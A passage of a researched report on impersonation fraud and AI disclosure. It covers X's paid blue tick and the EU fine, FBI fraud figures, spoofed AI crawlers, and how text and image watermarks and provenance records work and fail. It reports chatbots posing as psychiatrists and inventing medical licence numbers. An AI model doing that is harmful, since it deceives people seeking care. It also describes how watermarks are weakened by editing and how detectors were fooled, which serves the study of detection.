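Twitter introduced its blue tick in 2009 to show that a prominent account belonged to the person or organisation it named. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and soon began selling ticks for $8 a month. Within days, someone bought one for an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly and posted that insulin was free. Malwarebytes' *EU fines X $140m, tied to verification rules* attributes a fall of more than 4% in Eli Lilly's shares to the post, though a single day's fall can have other causes. Other buyers impersonated Tesla, Donald Trump and Tony Blair.

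In April 2023 the company, which Musk renamed X, began removing the tick from accounts that had earned it under the old rules unless they subscribed. X now explains on a help page that an account with a tick has a paid subscription and meets a few requirements, such as having a confirmed phone number and showing no signs of deception, but that the tick "does not mean that the account has been ID verified". Fortune (2024) reported that the change led to many fake accounts with ticks. Musk then promised free ticks to any account with more than 2,500 paying subscribers among its followers, so a tick no longer meant that its holder had paid.

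In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that €45 million of this was for the blue tick. The rest was for failings over advertising records and researchers' access to data. X's offence over the tick was to call users "verified" without meaningful checks, in a design that people remembered from the old system. The law does not require platforms to verify their users.

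Fabbri (2026) describes the Commission's evidence in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each account. Users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to find out what the tick meant. X also placed subscribers' replies higher, so buying a tick gave a fraudster a larger audience.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) sets out and rejects X's defence, which included the arguments that people generally knew the tick's new meaning and that any verification system makes mistakes. The first argument would be good if it were true, since a tick that everyone reads as "this person pays X" misleads nobody. But in July 2026 the European consumer organisation BEUC wrote that people on X still regularly called accounts with ticks "verified users".

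BEUC also observed that nearly all the accounts promoting dubious investments in its feed had ticks. But X shows paying accounts more prominently, so users will see plenty of ticks even if accounts with ticks are no more fraudulent than the rest. No count of frauds with and without the tick seems to be available.

X now calls the accounts "Premium" rather than "verified" in the EU and its closest neighbours, but the tick looks the same, and X tells readers of its help page that "It's business as usual." The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) covers advertising and data access, but not the tick. X and Musk appealed against the fine in February 2026. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X and Musk in court, and that the Commission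 said it was ready to defend its decision.

### When a mark is worth buying

In all three cases fraudsters could obtain the mark cheaply, people thought it guaranteed more than it did, and nobody policed its use well. Each condition affects whether a mark is worth having to a fraudster. Suppose Daniel's crew runs ten conversations a month from one account, 5% of them succeed, and each victim is worth $2,000. The account brings in an average of $1,000 a month. A tick that costs $8 a month pays for itself if it raises the success rate above 5.04%. If the tick doesn't make people more trusting, the rate won't rise and the crew loses the $8.

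Raising the price helps only a little. At $80 a month, the crew's success rate would still need to rise only to 5.4%. Suppose instead that the tick costs $8 but the platform examines every applicant, with a 10% chance of recognising Daniel and closing his account before he earns anything. The crew would then need a success rate of 5.6% in the remaining conversations. With a 50% chance of being caught, it would need just over 10%, double its rate without the tick.

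TRUSTe's fees also show why a high price isn't enough. A spammer with a large business can more easily pay several thousand dollars than a small honest shop can. By Spence's reasoning, the mark has to be harder for dishonest applicants to get than for honest ones, and a careful inspection achieves this because it is much harder for them to pass. But BBBOnLine's experience suggests that careful inspection is hard to provide for millions of accounts, and impostors don't need a mark that few honest people have.

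### An AI notice is a mark that Daniel avoids

Fraudsters wanted the padlock, the seal and the tick, whereas Daniel wants to avoid an AI notice. A profile without a notice helps him, and it meets all three conditions: it is free, and so cheaper than any badge; people can read too much into it; and the app will struggle to catch him.

Chrome's remedy for the padlock would be hard to apply to bots. The browser can label an unencrypted site "Not secure" because it can check for encryption itself. An app has no equally reliable way to detect a bot, so it can't simply label Daniel's profile "undisclosed AI".

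The fake "AI adviser" can copy the disclosure notice for free, and an authority that checks whether it disclosed would find nothing wrong. So far, people don't seem to read more into the notice than it says. In the experiments on disclosure, labelling something as AI-made or AI-assisted left trust unchanged or lowered it, so the adviser probably gains little from the notice alone. That could change if the notice came to look like a seal of approval, for instance if sites displayed it beside the words "complies with the EU AI Act". The statement might be true of the disclosure rule, but visitors could think it also covered the investment.

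### Badges for humans and for genuine AIs

A "human" badge would appeal to Daniel's crew for the same reasons the tick appealed to impersonators. If it required only a phone number and a bank card, the crew could buy a badge for every account. If it required a face or a passport, a crew member could pass the check once and hand the account to the bot. To prevent this, the app would have to repeat the check or find some other way to tie the badge to the person using the account.

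People would probably also read too much into the badge. Even a perfect one would show only that a person was typing, not that the person was honest. Caller authentication on phone networks has the same limit, since a fraudster can call from their own number.

A "verified AI" badge would show that a bot belongs to the company it names. It could help a bank's customers spot a fake bank assistant, provided that the app displays the badge in a part of the screen the bot can't control. Browsers put the padlock beside the address because websites couldn't alter that part of the screen, but some sites put pictures of padlocks on their own pages. An impostor could likewise paste a picture of the badge into a message.

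The badge's wording would matter too. The company behind the fake adviser could pass an identity check under its own name, and the badge would appear next to its invented returns. "Verified AI" might lead a visitor to think that someone had checked the advice. "Run by Example Investments Ltd" is harder to misread, but it helps only visitors who check whether Example Investments is reputable.

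## Reported impersonation fraud and fake AI agents

Americans sent the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025. Reported losses were $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to the FTC (2026). The FTC notes that impostor scams topped its list for the ninth year in a row, so these scams were common well before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation.

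Fraud statistics show which frauds take the most money, and so which ones an honesty norm could plausibly affect. They can't show whether honest bots make people easier to fool, because they don't compare people who use honest bots with people who don't.

### How much reported fraud involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counts complaints that mention AI. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) were AI-related, with losses of about $893 million (4.3% of the total).

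The share of losses is higher mainly because many AI-related complaints concern investment fraud, which costs victims far more than most other crimes. AI doesn't seem to make each fraud much more lucrative. The average loss in AI-related investment complaints was about $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all investment complaints. For romance scams, the AI-related average was lower, at about $30,400 compared with $40,100 overall.

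Many victims never complain, and AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, thinks the FBI's totals are probably a fraction of the real ones. That alone wouldn't change AI's share, as long as people cheated with AI complain about as often as everyone else. A bigger problem is that victims can't report AI they didn't notice. If the woman on the language app lost her savings and never learned that Daniel was a bot, she would file an ordinary investment complaint. The FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Some don't even know they are being cheated. According to SecureWorld (2026), this was true of 78% of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud the FBI contacted in 2025.

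The FBI also treats AI as an extra tag rather than a type of crime, and such tags are available only after someone has chosen a crime type, which probably lowers the count further. But some tagged complaints may not involve an AI impostor, since "AI-related" could include a human selling a worthless AI trading program.

It is too early to look for a trend, because the FBI did not record the tag in 2023 or 2024. The 2025 complaints also all came before Article 50 applied in Europe.

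### How the safe-account scam works

According to the FTC, some of the most costly impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. Suppose the woman on the language app gets a text that appears to come from her bank, asking whether she just spent $900 at an electronics shop. She replies that she hasn't. A minute later, a man calls her, spoofing the bank's number so that it appears on her phone. He thanks her for answering so quickly and says thieves have got into her account.

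He then tells her that the bank has opened a "safe account" for her and she must move her savings there before the thieves take them. He stays on the line while she makes the transfer. If her banking app shows a fraud warning, he says it refers to the thieves. The safe account belongs to his crew, who move the money elsewhere as soon as it arrives.

The victim makes the transfer herself, so she can lose everything she has access to. In another version, the caller asks for her login code and empties the account himself. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers by people posing as bank support. Losses totaled $359.7 million, or roughly $76,500 per complaint.

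The scam works because real banks text customers about unusual payments and phone them. The scammer borrows the bank's identity, and a notice that the caller is an AI would not prevent this, since a bot could make the same call as "your bank's AI assistant".

Fraudsters can use any name that people trust. Reports of government impostors rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of texts about unpaid road tolls that used the names of real toll programmes. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, describes a scheme in which fraudsters posed as IC3 staff. It was one of many "recovery scams", in which someone offers to get back money the victim has already lost.

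### Promises about what a bank will never ask

Banks and government agencies try to guard against impersonation by announcing what they will never do. The FTC, for instance, promises never to "tell you to transfer money". In June 2026 it joined other agencies, the American Bankers Association, Google and Microsoft in a two-week campaign called Never Ever, which publicised such promises.

In theory, a bank's promise never to ask for a transfer or a code is more useful than a name or an AI notice. Fraudsters can copy the bank's logo, phone number and notice, but they can't get the money without asking for a transfer or a code. If real banks never ask for these things, the customer can tell from the request that the call is fraudulent, without working out whether she is talking to a person or a machine. But she has to remember the promise while she is frightened. Banks also have to keep it,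 because a bank that phones customers and asks for a code teaches them to ignore the promise.

Whether these promises have reduced losses is less clear. The FTC announced Never Ever as the campaign began, so it had no results to report. Banks had been making similar promises for years, yet reported losses to business impostors rose from $866 million in 2024 to nearly $1 billion in 2025, with bank impostors taking the largest share. Losses might have risen even faster without the promises, so these totals don't show whether the promises helped. A bank could test its own promise by sending regular reminders of it to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves' losses.

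Prosecution recovers little of the money. The FTC has had a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies since 2024. It has brought a dozen cases and obtained more than $70 million for consumers, about 2% of one year's reported losses. The defendants it names are mostly firms selling things like health insurance and debt relief, so unlike Daniel's crew, they had a business to sue.

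### Which frauds an AI notice could stop

An honest notice that AI is being used can stop a fraud only if an AI does the talking or makes the pictures, and if the victim would back out on learning that. The table applies this test to the five kinds of online fraud with the highest reported losses. The figures come from the FBI, but the last column is a judgement.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2025 | AI-related losses | Would an honest AI notice spoil it? |
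|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | Often, if a false friend or a celebrity deepfake makes the pitch; not if the product is an "AI adviser" |
| Business email compromise (posing as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment) | $3,047 million | $30 million | Yes for a cloned voice, less often for an email |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | Rarely, since real companies use AI for support |
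| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | Usually |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | Rarely, since an agency might use AI too |

A notice would matter most in investment and romance fraud. AI-related losses in those two categories were $651 million, or 3.1% of all losses reported to the FBI. If a hidden AI had communicated with the victim in every investment and romance fraud, the figure would be $9.6 billion, or 46%.

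The true share is probably well below that upper limit. Cryptocurrency schemes accounted for $7.2 billion of the investment losses, and the FBI says that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes with the forced labour of trafficked people. When a captive worker types Daniel's messages, there is no AI to disclose. These organisations also use AI to produce thousands of different conversations quickly, so the share may be changing. But even when a bot writes the messages, its operators will leave out the notice unless the model refuses to hide that it is an AI.

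The same range roughly limits the harm that inference from silence could do by hiding bots, since people can only mistake a bot for a person when a bot is involved. That limit excludes the $2.9 billion that victims reported losing to tech support and government impersonation, where scammers could openly use an AI.

### Chatbots with false medical licences

Some chatbots already tell lies that an AI notice wouldn't correct. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to AI characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

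He told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. The bot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication would help, it replied, "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

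Anyone who opens Character.AI has chosen a site for talking to AI characters, so telling them that Emilie is an AI adds little. When the Shapiro Administration announced the suit, it said Pennsylvania's governor had proposed a law that would make companies periodically remind users that they aren't talking to a human. A reminder might lead some users to realise that Emilie can't be a licensed doctor, but others might assume that the state has started licensing AI. The lawsuit relies on a law against practising medicine without a licence, so it doesn't depend on disclosure, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm.

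These are still allegations, and the state lists no facts about a user who believed the bot. "You are her patient" also reads like an invitation to role-play. So the case is better evidence of how readily a bot will invent a licence than of how many people it deceives. Emilie also isn't a clear example of an impostor in the sense used for Daniel, because the bot didn't ask the investigator for money.

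Other companies' bots behave similarly. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that bots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers to a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA. The reporter chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, wrote a description that made the bot a doctor. As in Diep's experiment with neurosurgeon personas, the bots had a professional role and supplied false credentials to match.

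Some states have gone further than disclosure. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Unlike disclosure, a ban doesn't rely on users to draw the right conclusion from a notice. Character.AI said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy and would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. A shutdown would remove Emilie, but not the doctors on the other five sites.

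### Malware under ChatGPT's name

Criminals also borrow the names of real assistants. In May 2023 Meta reported that it had found about ten malware families posing as ChatGPT or similar tools since March, and had blocked more than 1,000 malicious web addresses from its apps. Some of the fake browser extensions included a working chatbot, which probably kept users from suspecting anything. Such a chatbot could truthfully identify itself as an AI while the extension stole the user's passwords.

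This is the second route from honest bots to impostors, but it is weak evidence that the criminals were exploiting ChatGPT's reputation for honesty. In early 2023 millions of people were searching for ChatGPT because it was new and famous. The criminals would probably have used its name even without that reputation.

### Bots that pose as known AI agents

Impostors also use AI companies' names to deceive websites. When someone asks ChatGPT about a web page, OpenAI's software may fetch the page under the name "ChatGPT-User", which it gives in the *user agent*, a line of text sent with each request. By convention, honest bots give their own names there, and many site owners use the names to decide which bots to admit. But the sender writes the line, so any program can send the name "ChatGPT-User".

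HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against bots, looked for fake AI crawlers in two weeks of traffic to its customers' sites in July 2025 (*AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed*, 2025). It compared each request with the network details that AI companies publish, and judged 5.7% of the requests using the names of AI crawlers to be fake, more than 2 million a day. For ChatGPT-User, the share was about one in six. The company writes that bots are expected to identify themselves and that attackers can "abuse this norm".

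DataDome, which also sells bot protection, found much less spoofing. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) lists 7.9 million fake ChatGPT-User requests and 16.4 million fake requests in the name of Meta's crawler in early 2026, when its network handled 7.9 billion AI agent requests in two months. PerplexityBot had the highest share of fakes, at nearly 2.4%, so the share for ChatGPT-User must have been lower. The two companies have different customers and may apply different tests, which could explain some of the gap.

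Both companies have an interest in making the problem look large, so measurements by people who don't sell protection are useful. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 40 days of traffic to 36 websites at Duke University. If at least 90% of a bot's requests came from one network, they treated requests from other networks as possible fakes. They found signs of spoofing for 18 bots, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, but usually fewer than five suspected fake requests per bot. The true numbers were probably higher, because the university already blocked many suspected fakes.

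Such counts can easily go wrong. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) analysed four weeks of logs from glasp.co, their site of YouTube summaries. Their network provider could not verify 50.6% of the requests that named ChatGPT-User. But every day of the study had roughly one unverified request for each verified one, which suggests that the provider was logging the same visits twice. Only 1.0% of the requests were both unverified and from networks that OpenAI isn't known to use.

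| Study | Name claimed | Share suspected to be fake |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security, July 2025 | ChatGPT-User | 16.5% |
| HUMAN Security, July 2025 | 16 AI crawlers together | 5.7% |
| DataDome, February 2026 | PerplexityBot | 2.4% |
| Watanabe and Nakayashiki, October–November 2026 | ChatGPT-User | 1.0% |
| Kim and colleagues, February–March 2025 | Googlebot | 0.4% |

Double logging probably doesn't explain HUMAN Security's high figure, even though nearly all its suspected fakes came from the same Microsoft network as the real ChatGPT-User. Duplicates should rise and fall with the real traffic, but the suspected fakes stayed close to 2 million a day while verified requests varied between about 9 and 12 million. A separate source was probably sending them, perhaps a scraping operation that had rented Microsoft servers as a disguise.

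### What a known name is worth

DataDome reports testing about 700,000 of the world's most visited websites with a bot that falsely claimed to be an AI agent. Most of the sites let it in, which the company calls "a free pass". But the test doesn't show that the AI name helped, because a site that admits everyone would have let the bot in under any name.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) provides the comparison missing from DataDome's figure. When bots on a university campus used the names of known AI agents and crawlers, between 17.7% and 27.8% of sites refused them, depending on the name. Only 5.7% refused an unknown research bot. Some sites may have refused the bots with AI names because their requests clearly didn't come from the AI companies' networks, so genuine agents might do better. Still, a scraper that only wants access would often do better with an unfamiliar name.

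Bots that identify themselves honestly therefore seem to be penalized for it, as people who admit using AI are. DataDome estimates that 80% of AI agents don't properly identify themselves, and this penalty may be one reason.

The names of well-known agents may become more valuable to impersonators as agents start to shop and book for people. Until now, a site could let good bots read its pages and forbid them to submit anything, but an agent that books a hotel room has to fill in forms and pay. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports a warning from Radware, another security company, that fake agents could use the permissions given to real ones to reach login pages and checkouts. The warning describes a weakness, and the article gives no count of attacks that used it.

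### Where websites differ from people

Spoofed agents are the closest real case of impostors exploiting honest self-identification. Reputable companies name their bots, site owners rely on the names, and scrapers copy them. The most copied name in HUMAN Security's data is ChatGPT-User, which sites have reason to welcome because ChatGPT can send them visitors. At glasp.co, it sent roughly 0.8 visitors for every page its agent fetched. HUMAN Security suspects that scrapers choose this name because many sites let the agent in for those visitors, but says it can't be sure.

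But a website's owner writes rules that admit or block bots by name. Years of good behavior by honest bots don't loosen those rules, as they might loosen a person's caution. The figures therefore can't show whether using honest assistants makes people less careful. They also provide no evidence of trust in AI as a class, since sites refused the well-known AI names more often than the unknown bot.

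Websites can also check an agent's claimed identity in ways that people can't. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that ChatGPT-User uses, and a site can automatically check every request against them. Some agents now also sign their requests cryptographically. Someone who gets a call from "your bank's AI assistant" has no such list, and the caller is pressing them to act before they can look anything up. The same trick might therefore work on many people even if it works on few websites.

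The harm is different too. The spoofed bots HUMAN Security reported mostly copied web pages. One page, an advertisement for a luxury home, received more than 54,000 fake requests. This copying costs site owners money and may help their competitors, but it doesn't take anyone's savings.

It is also unclear whether honest naming has increased the number of scrapers. Before AI companies had bots to imitate, scrapers could pretend to be Googlebot or an ordinary browser, and they still can. The AI names may have given them another disguise without giving them more reason to scrape. Similarly, fraud crews that couldn't pose as a well-known AI assistant could go back to posing as a bank.

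## Watermarks and provenance records

Any program can call itself "ChatGPT-User", but the marks that AI companies put on their models' output are harder to copy. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to AI output so that a detector can recognise it. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing who made it and how.

The woman on the language app can't see watermarks or provenance records. They could still help her if the app used them to find Daniel, but they could hurt her if she took their absence as proof that he is real.

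### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a random number determines which one it picks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark is a pattern across many such choices.

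In the simplest scheme, the developer keeps a secret key. Before choosing each word, the software combines the key with the previous few words to split the vocabulary in half, and makes the words in one half slightly more likely. The split changes with each word, so "grey" may be favoured in one sentence and not in the next, and readers don't notice the pattern. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the splits and count the favoured words.

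In ordinary text, about half the words will be favoured ones by chance. A 200-word passage should therefore contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If the detector counts 130, the passage scores

z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.2,

which means that the count is 4.2 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Only about one unmarked passage in 100,000 would score that high.

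Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a subtler method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged overall, but uses the key and the preceding words to generate the random number that settles each choice. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi can check whether the game followed it. The detector still looks for more agreement with the key than chance would produce.

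Google tested SynthID-Text on a portion of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant change in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Customers may still dislike having their text marked, even if the writing is just as good. According to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, OpenAI shelved a text watermark for ChatGPT in 2024 after internal research found that nearly a third of users would use the product less if it had one. Like the language school that discloses its practice bot, a developer that marks its text risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

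### Why a chat message is weak evidence

Suppose Daniel's messages carry the simple watermark and 65% of his words are favoured, as in the example. For a text of n words, z is about 0.3√n. A 20-word message would contain 13 favoured words instead of the 10 expected by chance, so z would be only 1.3. About 13% of unmarked messages of that length would have at least 13 favoured words by luck, so an app that acted on single messages would repeatedly flag real people as bots.

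OpenAI's tests of textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026, show the same problem with length. Rijo (2026) reports the results in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. When set to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake, the detector recognised about 80% of marked passages about psychology that were 200 tokens long (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those that were 400 tokens long. OpenAI said the rates were "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, where the writer has less choice of words.

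A 1% false-positive rate may be acceptable to a researcher checking one document. At that rate, an app that tested a million human users would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. The app could require a higher score before flagging anyone, but it would then miss more impostors.

The app would do better to test all of Daniel's messages together. A hundred messages of 20 words each would give a z-score of about 13, which is practically impossible by chance. But the app would need the detector from the developer of Daniel's model, and that model would have to mark short replies. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks and says that marking covers all the text they generate, wherever customers use them. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably under some settings. OpenAI's watermark is off by default for businesses that build on its models,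 and Daniel's crew would have no reason to turn it on.

The woman can't run the test herself because Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict their text detectors to approved users, such as researchers. OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

Even a clear result wouldn't show that Daniel is a bot. Text that Claude translates also carries the watermark, because Claude chose every word. On an app for language learners, many honest people presumably have an AI translate their messages or improve their grammar, so the app would have to combine the watermark with other evidence, such as replies that arrive within a second at all hours.

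### SynthID in pictures, video and sound

Marks in media files are easier for the public to check. SynthID, Google's family of watermarks, alters an image's pixels, a video's frames or a sound's waveform too slightly for people to notice. In October 2026 Google opened its detector to everyone, after more than a year of limited testing. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, and that Apple's will be added. People can also upload a file to Gemini, Search or Chrome and ask whether Google's AI made or altered it, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

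Google says that more than 180 billion images and videos carry its SynthID watermark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). That figure covers only content that Google and its partners chose to mark. Working out how often a detector would recognise an AI picture would also require the number of AI pictures without the mark, which nobody knows.

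### What a provenance record contains

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Camera makers, editing programs and AI companies use it. When ChatGPT makes a picture, OpenAI's software writes a short statement of where the picture came from and how it was made or edited. It then computes a digital fingerprint of the picture and signs the statement and fingerprint with OpenAI's private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that OpenAI signed the record and that nobody has changed the picture since.

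LeeYouk notes that C2PA records help verify where something came from but do not establish that it is accurate. A photographer could stage a scene, and the record would still correctly show that a camera took the picture.

A provenance record holds more detail than a watermark but is much easier to lose. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), uploading a file, taking a screenshot or changing the format can remove the record. The signer's name and the editing history disappear with it, and the picture then looks like one that never had a record. OpenAI also adds a SynthID watermark to its images as a backup because watermarks are more likely to survive a screenshot.

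### Lost marks and false marks

The text figures above are for unedited passages. After people or software changed a quarter of the words, OpenAI's detector recognised only 17% of marked text. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely, but replacing every word will. A post on Adobe Experience League describes earlier research by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who found that a watermark could survive paraphrasing but was weakened, so the detector needed more text. A watermark may therefore survive routine editing in a long document, but often won't in a few paragraphs.

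Image watermarks seem to hold up better in everyday use. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by uploading AI files to social media and downloading them again. Most of the original marks were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read survived. People who try to defeat detection may succeed more often. In August the news site Indicator reported that it had found detectors at six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

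Marks can also end up on genuine work, often by accident. If someone asks Claude to convert or proofread a document she wrote herself, the document may come back with Claude's mark. In 2024 Meta's platforms labeled photographs "Made with AI" after photographers had used an AI tool for minor edits, such as extending a background. Meta changed the label to "AI Info" after complaints (Leibowicz, 2024, *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*).

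Someone could also forge a mark to make people dismiss a real photograph as AI-generated. A study for the European Commission (2026) calls existing text-marking techniques promising and counts resistance to forgery as part of a mark's reliability. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't appear to have published forgery rates for the marks they now use. Forging a C2PA record in OpenAI's name should be harder, since the forger would need OpenAI's private key.

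### How much AI content platforms label

Since the marks are invisible, most people will learn about them only if a platform reads them and adds a label. Researchers have audited platforms by uploading AI files and checking which ones get labels. In the first such audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 AI posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the September test, which used 17 files from ten AI tools.

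| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

The files differed, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Instagram seems to have improved a great deal, because in September it labelled all five files from the three companies that Indicator had used in March. But it places some of its labels only in the post's description, where people scrolling past won't see them. YouTube may have got worse in one respect. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, noted that YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI in March, but in September it missed OpenAI's video.

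Labeling depended on the AI tool as much as on the platform. Every upload made with Google's Gemini got a label. Files from the video tool Kling also contained identifying metadata, but only one of the seven uploads got a label.

These uploads came from researchers who left the marks in place, so they show how labelling works when the uploader cooperates. To see what happens otherwise, Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched other people's posts for words such as "war" and "flood". They identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 had a label, and LeeYouk's 33% figure comes from this result. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly half. The count also leaves out any fakes too good for the researchers to recognise.

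Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels much more often on AI content they had located by searching for words such as "aigenerated". They suggest that people who tag posts this way are more willing to declare AI content and less likely to remove the marks. If so, labels are most common on posts that already disclose AI use, and posts meant to pass as real are more likely to lack them.

It is harder to tell how often platforms label genuine material by mistake. Five posts in the sample had a platform's AI label, although the researchers found no clear sign of AI in them. These posts could be genuine and mislabeled, or they could be fakes good enough to show no clear sign of AI.

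### What the law requires of marks

The EU's marking duty, which covers text as well as media files, has also applied to older systems since 2 December 2026. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June to help companies comply. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for demonstrating compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). The code has around 190 signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta declined to sign, but the duty in Article 50 still applies to it.

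Companies have interpreted the duty differently. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. When OpenAI announced textGrain, it planned to mark ChatGPT's text by default only for eligible users in the EU.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer a detection tool and to embed in AI-generated images, video and audio information about their origin. The act leaves out text, as the think tank CEPA points out. China's hidden labels go in a file's metadata.

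None of these marking rules applies well to Daniel's messages. According to the United Nations University, the EU code excludes text under 200 tokens, and almost everything he writes is shorter than that. California's law doesn't cover text. China's hidden label goes in file metadata, which a chat message pasted into an app doesn't have.

### What a missing mark shows

A mark is good evidence that a cooperating company's AI helped produce an item. A missing mark says little about the item's origin, because the item may come from a person, a model whose mark was lost, or a model that never added one. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* notes that many open-source models still produce unmarked content. The Next Web (2026) complains that Anthropic's mark "catches the honest and misses the deliberate".

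In the language app example, 70 silent accounts remain after the honest bots have disclosed, 60 of them people and 10 impostors. Suppose the app can test each account's messages with a detector that recognises 80% of marked text and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text. Suppose also that none of the people use AI to write. If all ten impostors ran on marked models, an account that passed the test would have a 3.3% chance of being an impostor, down from 14.3%. If only one of the ten did, the chance would be 13.3%, barely below the original 14.3%, and about 40% of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

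Getting more honest developers to comply doesn't change that result, because it depends on which models the impostors choose. A rule requiring every commercial model to mark its text would help only while impostors kept using commercial models. The rule might still be worth having if the alternatives were much worse at conversation or harder to run.

Readers can't see a hidden watermark, so its absence can't by itself make them trust a message. Watermarking text therefore probably does little to encourage inference from silence, at least while the detectors stay private. With pictures, however, platforms turn some of the marks into visible labels, and in experiments unlabelled pictures gained a little credibility once labels were in use. Public detectors can lead people to the same mistake. Someone who uploads Daniel's profile picture to one and learns that it has no watermark may trust that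 result more than a missing label, because she took the trouble to check.

That result would be correct but useless if the picture were a stolen photograph of a real man. It would be just as useless, and more misleading, if an open model had made the picture. OpenAI's public tool gives no definite answer when it finds no mark, which is the right policy, but people may still draw their own conclusions, as many of Pennycook and colleagues' participants did about headlines without a stamp. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with a detector, in which some people check a fake picture, get a negative result and then decide whether to trust the picture's owner.

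Marking is more useful for tracing the output of companies that cooperate. Platforms can use it to label AI pictures when uploaders forget to, and a newspaper can use it to check whether an image came from ChatGPT. It could also help investigators if Daniel's crew carelessly used a marked model. But Claude's watermark contains nothing about the customer, so it would lead investigators only to Anthropic, and they would still have to find out who paid for the account.

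## Verifying people, companies and AI agents

Even a perfect watermark would show only which company's model wrote Daniel's messages. To find out who is sending them, the app would need proof from the sender that an impostor can't easily copy. AI agents, companies and people can all now give such proof, with varying success.

A proof protects people best when they can treat its absence as a warning. They can do this only when honest senders are able to prove themselves and nearly all of them do, as in Grossman's example of the apple boxes. Which honest senders need to provide proof depends on whether the impostor claims to be someone in particular or just to be human.

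### How a bot signs its web requests

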